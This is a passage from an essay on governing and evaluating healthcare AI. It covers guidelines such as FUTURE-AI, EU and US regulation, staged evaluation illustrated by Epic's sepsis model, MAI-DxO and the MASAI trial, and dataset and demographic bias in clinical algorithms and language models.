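*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023; published in the *BMJ* in 2025) is probably the most detailed attempt to turn values into checkable requirements for healthcare AI in general. It sets out six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Universality means that a tool works outside the setting where its developers built it, and traceability means that people can document and monitor it throughout its life. Under these principles and a "general" heading, the guideline lists 30 best practices, which a consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on over two years. The consortium highly recommends 26 of them for tools that clinicians will use on patients, but fewer than half for research prototypes.

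The consortium breaks each practice into steps, with examples. Three of the practices show how far down the hierarchy this goes:

- **Evaluating fairness.** The developers choose the attributes to compare, such as age, sex or skin colour, and define a measure and a criterion. They test for bias, try out corrections, check whether these make the tool less accurate, and report any bias that remains in an information leaflet and the technical documentation.
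- **Periodic auditing.** Someone sets a schedule, for example once or twice a year, and decides what the audit will cover. The auditors, who may be an internal team or an outside company, use new data from the local hospital. The hospital or developer then updates the tool if necessary, reports the results to managers and clinicians, and monitors the effect of the update.
- **Defining the need for explanations.** The developers ask clinicians, technicians and patients whether the tool has to explain itself at all. Lekadir and colleagues suggest that explanations are unnecessary when a tool only outlines structures in an image, but critical when it makes a diagnosis.

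These practices describe the activity and the evidence well but, unlike the sepsis chain, mostly don't specify the owner or the threshold. Where Lekadir and colleagues do give a threshold, it is only an example, and whether a tool passes depends heavily on the measure used. They suggest that a tool could count as fair if its statistical parity difference is between −0.1 and 0.1. This is the difference between the shares of two groups that the tool flags, whether or not the people flagged have the condition. If false alarms are equally common in both groups, the invented sepsis tool flags 22% of group B and 23% of everyone else, so it easily passes. Yet it catches only 60% of the sepsis cases in group B, compared with 82% among everyone else. It would therefore fail if the same margin of 0.1 were applied to the true positive rate (sensitivity), which Lekadir and colleagues also list as a possible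 measure.

The guideline is general partly because of how the consortium reached agreement. The organisers discarded recommendations that drew significant negative feedback in an early survey, most of which suggested specific methods. In later discussions, many experts considered it impractical to require third-party clinical evaluations, especially where resources are limited. These are reasonable grounds for keeping the guideline general, since a method that suits an image reader may not suit a chatbot. But a hospital that adopts it must still write most of the thresholds for deciding whether a particular tool is good enough.

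Solanki, Grundy and Hussain (2022), in *Operationalising ethics in artificial intelligence for healthcare*, start with human values, one level above principles. They use the four of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values that software engineering publications mention most: security, self-direction, benevolence and universalism. Under these they place 11 ethical principles from a review of AI guidelines. For example, non-maleficence falls under security, while autonomy, dignity and privacy fall under self-direction. They then list actions for developers at each stage of a system's life.

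They call the mapping from values to principles arbitrary and use it only to organise the material, so no one can use the upper levels to justify the lower ones. Transparency, for instance, comes under benevolence. Someone who thought it served self-direction would check whether patients had received information they could use to make a choice, which is a different check from whether a developer had published the model's error rates.

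The mapping also does not ensure that every principle leads to an action. Solanki and colleagues include redress in their definition of justice, but none of the 58 actions in their summary table provides redress to a harmed patient. Of those actions, 36 concern data and only five concern deployment and monitoring. This is understandable in a framework for developers, but it leaves little for a hospital to do.

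South Korea's National Institutes of Health published a research checklist in August 2023 that assigns tasks more explicitly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research*, explain that its developers adapted the WHO principles and expanded the four phases of a clinical trial into six stages:

1. preliminary ethics review
2. creating datasets
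3. model development
4. training, validation and evaluation
5. application
6. monitoring after deployment

Each stage of the checklist has questions, the relevant principles and a list of reviewers. An institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, examines the plan for the model, and a similar board reviews the data. Using existing committees makes the checklist easier to adopt, and many medical researchers already know its clinical-trial structure.

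The reviewers become less definite towards the end, and for monitoring they are researchers, developers, suppliers, users and the government. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not clearly define responsibilities, relies on self-regulation and had not been tested in practice.

### Yes-or-no questions, grades and open questions

Many of the Korean questions are yes-or-no questions. One is whether researchers have validated the model on datasets from other settings. Such questions are quick to answer and easy to audit, but people can often answer yes just for carrying out an activity, whatever the result. A developer who tested a model at another hospital and got poor results could truthfully say yes. Vague adjectives cause a similar problem. Another of the Korean questions is whether the data quality is "recognized as high", and without a definition of "high", the person answering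 sets the standard.

A grade records how well a system does, which makes products easier to compare. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) mentions a scheme, modelled on energy-efficiency labels, that rates how far AI systems meet ethical principles. But a single grade can combine measures that should stay separate, such as the sepsis tool's overall sensitivity and its sensitivity for group B. Developers also have a reason to aim just above a grade boundary and then stop.

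Open questions are best when nobody knows yet what to look for. The Korean checklist includes an open question about the model's purpose and a request for a risk-benefit analysis. But a fluent writer can respond with good intentions alone, and it is hard to fail any answer if the reviewers have not agreed what would count as a bad one.

A sensible approach is to start with open questions and use the answers to write closed ones. FUTURE-AI partly works this way, since the practices under most of its principles begin with identifying what matters for each tool, such as likely sources of bias. In the sepsis example, the hospital might first ask nurses and patients whom the tool could serve badly. If they named group B, it could ask whether the tool's sensitivity for group B was within five percentage points of its sensitivity for everyone else. That question has a definite answer, which in this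 example is no.

### When a list becomes law

The European Union's AI Act turns many of the same values into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Its requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, and it divides duties between developers and deployers. Before developers sell a system, they must also put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements.

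A healthcare AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It may be, or be part of, a product that EU safety law already regulates, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* includes medical devices in this class. Or it may have a use that the Act lists separately, such as pricing health insurance. The Act does not treat all healthcare AI as high-risk, although Lekadir and colleagues write that it does. For example, a tool that only arranges staff rotas in a clinic is not a medical device, but the Act might cover it as software for managing workers.

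None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. If the hospital in the invented example were in the EU, its sepsis tool would probably be a medical device, so the later date would apply. Existing medical device law already covers such a tool.

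One reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that these standards are meant to help companies turn the legal requirements into concrete processes. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but an engineer cannot test for that without knowing what is appropriate for a given use. So even a detailed law needs further specification before anyone can fully check compliance.

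The United States has relied on disclosure for predictive tools supplied with certified health-record software. A January 2024 rule from the federal office for health information technology (ONC, 2024) requires companies that sell the software to give users detailed information about these tools. This information, often called a "model card", is meant to let healthcare organisations see how developers built, trained and validated a tool, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*. The rule sets no minimum performance, so a company can comply by accurately disclosing that its tool works poorly. The hospital then has to read the information and decide what is acceptable.

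This duty may soon end. In December 2025 the same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model-card requirements and more than half of the criteria for certifying such software. Comments closed on 27 February 2026, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. In late August ASTP/ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal, so the 2024 duty remained in force. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the model-card criteria would be removed as soon as the office published a final rule.

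Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI as its reasons. Disclosure is an instrumental good, so it is fair to judge it by its usefulness. But the 2024 rule was less than two years old when the office made its proposal, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that disclosure does not work. Hospitals can protect themselves by requiring the same information before they buy, although a small clinic may lack the bargaining power to insist.

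### Whether checklists replace judgement

Some philosophers doubt that a list of requirements can capture good conduct. Furlan defends the view that morality is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules can state all the exceptions to a moral principle. He cites John McDowell, who argued that any code, however carefully drawn up, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Beauchamp himself accepts that rules are not always available and that people must take responsibility for how they apply principles. Hardman and Hutchinson, in *Rules, practices and principles*, argue that principles get their meaning from the practices in which people use them. This suggests that someone who knows only the checklist may not understand what it is for.

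This seems right about morality as a whole, but a hospital needs only to catch common and serious failures, not to have a complete code. Suppose that in a quarter with a severe flu outbreak, doctors give antibiotics to 60 flagged patients who turn out not to have sepsis. The hospital has exceeded its threshold of 50, although the doctors may have acted well given what they knew. The requirement obliges the pharmacist to report the number and the medical director to respond, but it does not forbid doctors to treat any of these patients. After looking at the cases, the director may conclude that the threshold was too strict for an outbreak. Without a threshold, there might have been no review.

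Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden (2020), in *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health*, argue that the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines allow too much local discretion to make AI trustworthy around the world. But discretion can also protect people. Khan, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations*, offer a flexible framework so that each Indigenous community can adapt it to its own culture and form of government. The two positions are easier to reconcile when one considers who has the discretion, because a community deciding what respect for its own data requires is in a very different position from a company deciding how accurate its own product has to be.

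People may still fill in a checklist without thinking. Solanki and colleagues support checklists that practitioners help to design, and Yurrita and colleagues combine their list of criteria with open discussion among the people a system affects. Both seem worthwhile, though neither guarantees careful answers. The hospital could also let the medical director override a requirement, as long as the director records why. If the director overrides the antibiotics threshold every quarter, either the threshold is wrong or the hospital has stopped taking it seriously, and the written reasons should help to show which.

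## Evaluating a system before it is used on patients

A threshold for sensitivity or false alarms protects patients only if someone measures the system against it. Developers and hospitals usually do this in stages, starting with old patient records and ideally ending with a trial that tests whether the system improves patients' outcomes.

Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, drew up such a sequence from 41 papers. Before building anything, they recommend, developers should define the clinical problem, the outcomes and the measures of success, preferably in public, so that nobody can later switch to a measure on which the system happens to do well. Developers should also check whether an existing tool or a much simpler model would do. Testing then proceeds roughly as follows:

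| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The developer tests the system on records that it kept out of the training data | Whether the system has learned more than its training records | Whether it works in other hospitals |
| External validation | Researchers test it on patients from another hospital or period | Whether its accuracy carries over | Whether it works on live data at a particular hospital |
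| Silent running | The system processes current patients' data, but staff do not see the output | Local accuracy, the number and timing of alerts, and faults in the data feed | What staff would do with the output |
| Trial with users | Clinicians or patients make decisions with and without the system, often on written cases | Whether people decide better with it | Whether better decisions improve anyone's health |
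| Trial on patient outcomes | Researchers assign patients at random to care with or without the system | Whether patients do better | Whether the result holds elsewhere, or after the system changes |

Researchers have also agreed on what studies at several of these stages should report. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Crossnohere, Elsaid and colleagues, 2022) reviews 14 frameworks, including DECIDE-AI for a system's early use in clinics, SPIRIT-AI for trial plans and CONSORT-AI for trial results. A hospital can use these reporting guidelines to find what a vendor's study left out. But like the US model-card rule, they cover what to disclose and don't set a minimum level of performance.

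### Held-out data and simulated cases

A test on held-out data can reveal that a system has memorised its training records, but not that it relies on the habits of doctors at a particular hospital. If those doctors order a certain blood test whenever they suspect sepsis, the system may learn to raise an alert after that test. It will do well on the held-out records because the same doctors produced them.

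Developers often test diagnostic systems on written cases. Microsoft published a prominent example in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and describes it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Unlike an exam question that supplies all the facts, this tests whether the system can identify the information it needs.

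On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials and 22% for physicians without them, as Park (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These are large differences, and the emergency cases suggest that the advantage extends beyond rare diseases. But the physicians were generalists working alone, and Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. He adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying language models, so other developers could probably get similar results.

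EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients. Real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly. The journal's cases are also unusually hard, so they provide little evidence of how often the system would send someone with a minor illness for an unnecessary biopsy. The study justifies testing MAI-DxO in hospitals, which Microsoft is arranging with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but not using it routinely.

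### External validation of the Epic sepsis model

The history of Epic Systems' first sepsis model shows why hospitals need more than a developer's own figures. Epic, a US company that sells health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

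Wong, Otles and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC) of Epic's sepsis prediction model, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Wong, Otles and colleagues found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

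The model also added little to what doctors were already doing. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the patients the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway.

Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by relying on these orders and then warn doctors of something they already knew.

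*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that had read only the most favourable validation would have thought Epic's own figure was right.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for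 the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

The second version is clearly better, but two details in the results would matter to a hospital considering buying it. The University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold might therefore miss many more patients, or send its nurses many more alerts, than it expected. Without a blood count, the model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour, and the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

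The comparison is evidence that the new version ranks patients by risk better than the old one. It does not show that either version saves lives, because Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design it to measure that. They advise hospitals to validate the model locally, and an Epic spokesperson quoted by the journalist Anuja Vaidya said this matched the company's own guidance.

### Silent running and the size of a local sample

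The safest way to validate a tool locally is to run it silently. The tool scores current patients, but nobody on the ward sees the scores, so the patients' care doesn't change. Afterwards the hospital can count the alerts and see how many came before a doctor recognised the problem.

Accuracy is harder to measure once the alerts are live. Under the definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who would not otherwise have met the definition, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have run both versions silently, but their hospitals already depended on the model for care. They found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. A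 hospital installing its first such tool can avoid the problem by running it silently before anyone relies on the alerts.

The run has to be long enough. Suppose the hospital in the invented example wants to check that its tool catches 80% of sepsis cases. The number of cases it needs, *n*, depends on the expected sensitivity, *p*, and the margin of error, *d*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

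The figure 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05, *n* is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. Only patients with sepsis count towards this number, and the hospital sees 500 of them a year, so it needs almost six months and about 4,900 admissions. Halving the margin to 0.025 would take four times as many cases, or nearly two years.

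A shorter test can be misleading. In four weeks the hospital would see about 38 cases, so the estimated detection rate would have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. A tool that catches 80% of cases could easily appear to catch 70% or 90%. Even six months would yield only about 25 cases in group B, so checking performance by group requires a longer test or data from several hospitals.

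Collecting the cases also takes work. Staff have to check the roughly 3,800 patients whom the tool did not flag in those six months to find any who had sepsis. Reviewing only the alerts would show how many were correct, but not how many cases the tool had missed.

### Testing people with the system

An accurate system may still not help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any method they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

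When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at identifying conditions.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. When a model did suggest the right condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described very similar symptoms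 of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real people would have revealed the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Simulated participants did better than real ones, and their results were only weakly related to real people's results. This is a reason for caution about Microsoft's simulated cases too, although a doctor would probably give MAI-DxO fuller information than a member of the public gives a chatbot.

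Because Bean and colleagues assigned people at random, their study is good evidence that these models did not help these participants. But the participants were acting out a scenario, and someone who is really ill might describe the symptoms more carefully or be too frightened to. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how today's chatbots would perform, but developers still need to test new ones with real people, because the models' exam scores did not predict the failure.

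The hospital in the sepsis example could run a similar test by giving its nurses past patients' records, showing the tool's alerts for a randomly chosen half, and comparing how early the nurses recognised sepsis with and without them. This would also give a first indication of whether nurses improve on the tool or just follow it.

### A trial with patients: MASAI

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening on real patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, the software sent each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one arrangement or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

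Earlier results showed that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. But finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some would never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round, or within two years of the last one.

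*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, which would be a ratio of 1.20. The interval's upper limit of 1.18 met that standard. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

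Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups. Together these results strongly support the arrangement in a programme like Sweden's, since it saved radiologists a great deal of time without any sign of harm. They are weaker evidence for countries where one radiologist reads each scan, because AI would not replace a second reader there. They also cannot justify letting the software read scans alone, because the trial did not test that.

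### The evidence behind authorised devices

Few AI systems have been tested in a trial like MASAI, which AuntMinnie described as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. Meanwhile, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 AI medical devices, according to *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026).

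That total does not show how many devices have good clinical evidence. Nichol and colleagues cite studies which found that most AI tools evaluated by the FDA lack a report of the demographic make-up of their training data, and that most clinical trials of AI took place at a single centre. Systematic reviews have also criticised medical AI research for measuring outcomes with little clinical relevance and for a high risk of bias. A hospital should therefore ask to see the studies behind an authorised device and note which stage they reached. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them.

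### Whether fast-changing systems need randomised trials

Some researchers doubt that randomised trials suit AI. Morley and colleagues point out that such trials traditionally test a single fixed treatment, such as a drug, whereas a developer may update an AI system as soon as the trial is over. An AI system's effect also depends on how people use it, which makes results harder to reproduce. For some clinical problems, there is also no agreed standard for the right answer. Morley and colleagues still regard a randomised trial as the ideal, but they report broad acceptance that it is not always possible. One alternative is to compare patients' outcomes before and after a hospital installs the system, which gives an estimate of its effect, though a biased one.

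A comparison of outcomes before and after a hospital installs a tool can be seriously biased. If deaths from sepsis fell in the year after installation, the cause might be the tool or, equally, extra nurses or a mild winter. Random assignment deals with this because such changes affect the groups with and without the tool alike.

MASAI showed that researchers can run a large randomised trial of AI within ordinary care. But its main result came out more than four years after the first women joined, and developers of language models would have replaced their products several times in that period.

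The number of patients needed is another obstacle. Suppose that one in ten patients with sepsis dies in the invented hospital, which is within the range that Wong, Currey and colleagues recorded. A trial would need about 3,200 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. If the hospital treats 500 sepsis patients a year, recruiting that many would take almost 13 years. It would have to join with other hospitals or choose an outcome that changes more readily, such as the time until a patient receives antibiotics, though faster treatment matters only as a means to survival. A trial using that outcome is feasible, since Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a randomised study from 2022 of whether a sepsis warning system in an emergency department led to faster antibiotics.

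How much an update undermines an old trial depends on what the update changes. If a new version of the sepsis tool sends the same kind of alert to the same nurses, a trial of the old version is still decent evidence about whether alerts lead to earlier treatment. The hospital may only need to run the new version silently and check that it is at least as accurate. If the new version orders antibiotics automatically, the old trial provides very little evidence. Morley and colleagues also suggest licensing some systems for a limited period, after which the developer would have to validate them again.

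Frequent updates are therefore a weak reason to skip randomised trials altogether. The case for a trial is strongest when a system could do serious harm or would replace an existing safeguard, as the software in the MASAI trial replaced many second readings. It is weaker for a tool that only reorders a list of routine appointments.

### A panel on trials of autonomous AI

Trials are most urgently needed for autonomous AI, which screens for a disease or makes a recommendation without a specialist checking it at the time. Nichol and colleagues asked 14 US experts how seven established principles of research ethics should apply to trials of such systems. Their example was software that examines photographs of children's and teenagers' eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness.

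The experts answered two surveys and then met online. Consensus required 80% agreement, and only ten experts completed the second survey, so eight people were enough to reach it. They agreed on nine statements but were evenly split on whether evaluating AI differs significantly from evaluating any other clinical intervention. The experts who saw little difference tended to argue that bias and poor consent have always been problems in medical research.

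The final recommendations include testing a system in the kinds of clinic that will use it, comparing it with current care, and deciding before the trial how large a gap in performance between groups would rule out deployment. These recommendations are sensible and more specific than those in most frameworks. But the panel was small and entirely American, and one of the researchers, Michael Abramoff, is a director of Digital Diagnostics, which makes software of this kind.

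Choosing what to compare the software with is a moral decision as well as a technical one. The experts agreed that researchers should first compare it with an ophthalmologist, and several feared that poorer patients would get the software while richer ones saw a specialist. But in the example, young people from poorer families were less likely to have the recommended eye screening and more likely to have the disease. A slightly less accurate test could find more disease among them than a better one if more of them took it. One expert pointed out that this software had proved more accurate than clinicians, so the worry about second-rate care applies more to other tools.

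Finding the disease helps only if treatment follows, and the experts disagreed about what researchers owe a child who screens positive and never sees a specialist. One asked whether the team could just observe how many families made an appointment, or had to make appointments for those who didn't. Making the appointments protects the children in the trial, but the results will then overstate how many would get treatment in an ordinary clinic. As a compromise, the same expert suggested that the team wait for a reasonable period, record who had made an appointment, and then arrange one for everyone else.

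## Finding and correcting bias inherited from health data

An evaluation can show that a system works worse for some patients without showing why. The cause is often dataset bias. In the invented example, the sepsis tool catches 60% of cases in group B and 82% among the other 9,000 patients (group A). The hospital and the developer have to find the cause of that gap before they can close it.

### How bias enters the data

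Bias may come from who is in the data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that most health datasets cover only a few countries, and that minority groups can be under-represented even there. It mentions an algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury that worked less well for women because of a sex imbalance in its training data. Collecting records only from large city hospitals leaves out people in remote areas, and requiring consent leaves out patients who refuse.

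The information staff record can also differ between groups. People who cannot afford to travel to appointments have fewer test results on file, and a category such as "other" can hide a small ethnic group entirely. Frequent patients have more data on file, which a model can wrongly treat as signs of illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening and accidental injury. These identify people who use a lot of health care, though neither is relevant to stroke, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

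Another source of bias is the label, the recorded outcome that a system learns to predict. Suppose doctors at the invented hospital suspect sepsis less readily in group B. They will then record some of that group's sepsis cases as "no sepsis", and a tool trained on those records will learn not to flag similar patients. A test on the same records will count these missed cases as correct predictions. Biased labels are harder to detect than missing patients because they distort the test as well as the training.

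Finally, instruments may measure some people less accurately. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, read too high in people with darker skin. A sepsis tool that uses those readings will treat some of these patients as healthier than they are. The way doctors interpret a measurement can have a similar effect. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that doctors had disproportionately missed lung disease in Black patients, and that in 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel decided that interpretation should no longer take race and ethnicity into account. Older records may still contain the earlier interpretations.

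Removing race from the data does not solve these problems. Alderman and colleagues note that algorithms can infer race from other information without being trained to. An algorithm can also be biased without inferring race if the label it learns to predict already reflects unequal treatment.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known example comes from US programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to help choose patients. They apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

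The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

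The algorithm's developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care without using race, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The likely reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional check, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

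Doctors had some say in who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised their share to 26.9%.

Changing the label had a much larger effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters only if the aim is to save money.

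The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84% to 7,758. They left the rest of the model unchanged, and in 2019 they were planning to include the improvements in a future version.

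This is strong evidence that a badly chosen label can cause serious bias and that replacing it can remove most of that bias with little effort. But the 84% is a change in scores on past data, so it does not show that any patient became healthier. The 46.5% comes from the simulated swap, and none of the relabelled algorithms came close to that figure.

### A skin tool with almost no data on the darkest skin

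Google's skin tool had a different fault, too little data on the darkest skin. In 2020 the company developed an algorithm that identified skin conditions, including melanoma, as well as dermatologists did and better than general practitioners or nurses. It launched a phone app based on the algorithm, DermAssist, in 2021 and released it in Europe to people of all skin tones. But *Ethics of AI in Medicine* reports that only 46 of the 16,530 training samples (about one in 360) and one of the 4,146 validation samples showed the darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale.

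With a single sample, the measured accuracy for the darkest skin type can only be 0% or 100%. The tool could have been excellent or useless on that skin type without visibly changing its overall score. This validation therefore could not show whether the tool worked well or badly for people with dark skin.

Critics questioned the reliability of Google's app for darker-skinned patients. Google marketed it as a search tool, not a diagnostic device, although its publicity may have led people to think it could diagnose them. In the EU the app carried a safety mark as a Class I medical device, which amounts to self-certification. In March 2024 it still had no US authorisation, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* said that new European law might soon rule out self-certification. Calling the app a search tool may have reduced the evidence Google had to supply, but someone worried about a mole would probably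 use it the same way whatever Google called it.

The developers needed many more images of dark skin to train and test the tool, and a new label would not have helped here.

### Language models and a patient's stated background

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, so researchers can rarely count how many patients of each kind they have learned from. Researchers can instead change one detail in a case and see whether the model's advice changes. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, did this with nine models and 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. They wrote 32 versions of each case with the same clinical details, one with no description of the patient's background and 31 with different descriptions.

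The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having a high income.

Because only the description changed, this is good evidence that the description caused the difference. More care is not always better, since an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient. Newer models may behave differently, but a hospital can repeat the method on any model it is considering. Changing one stated label may underestimate the effect, because real patients also reveal their background through their language, address and medical history.

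### Documenting the data

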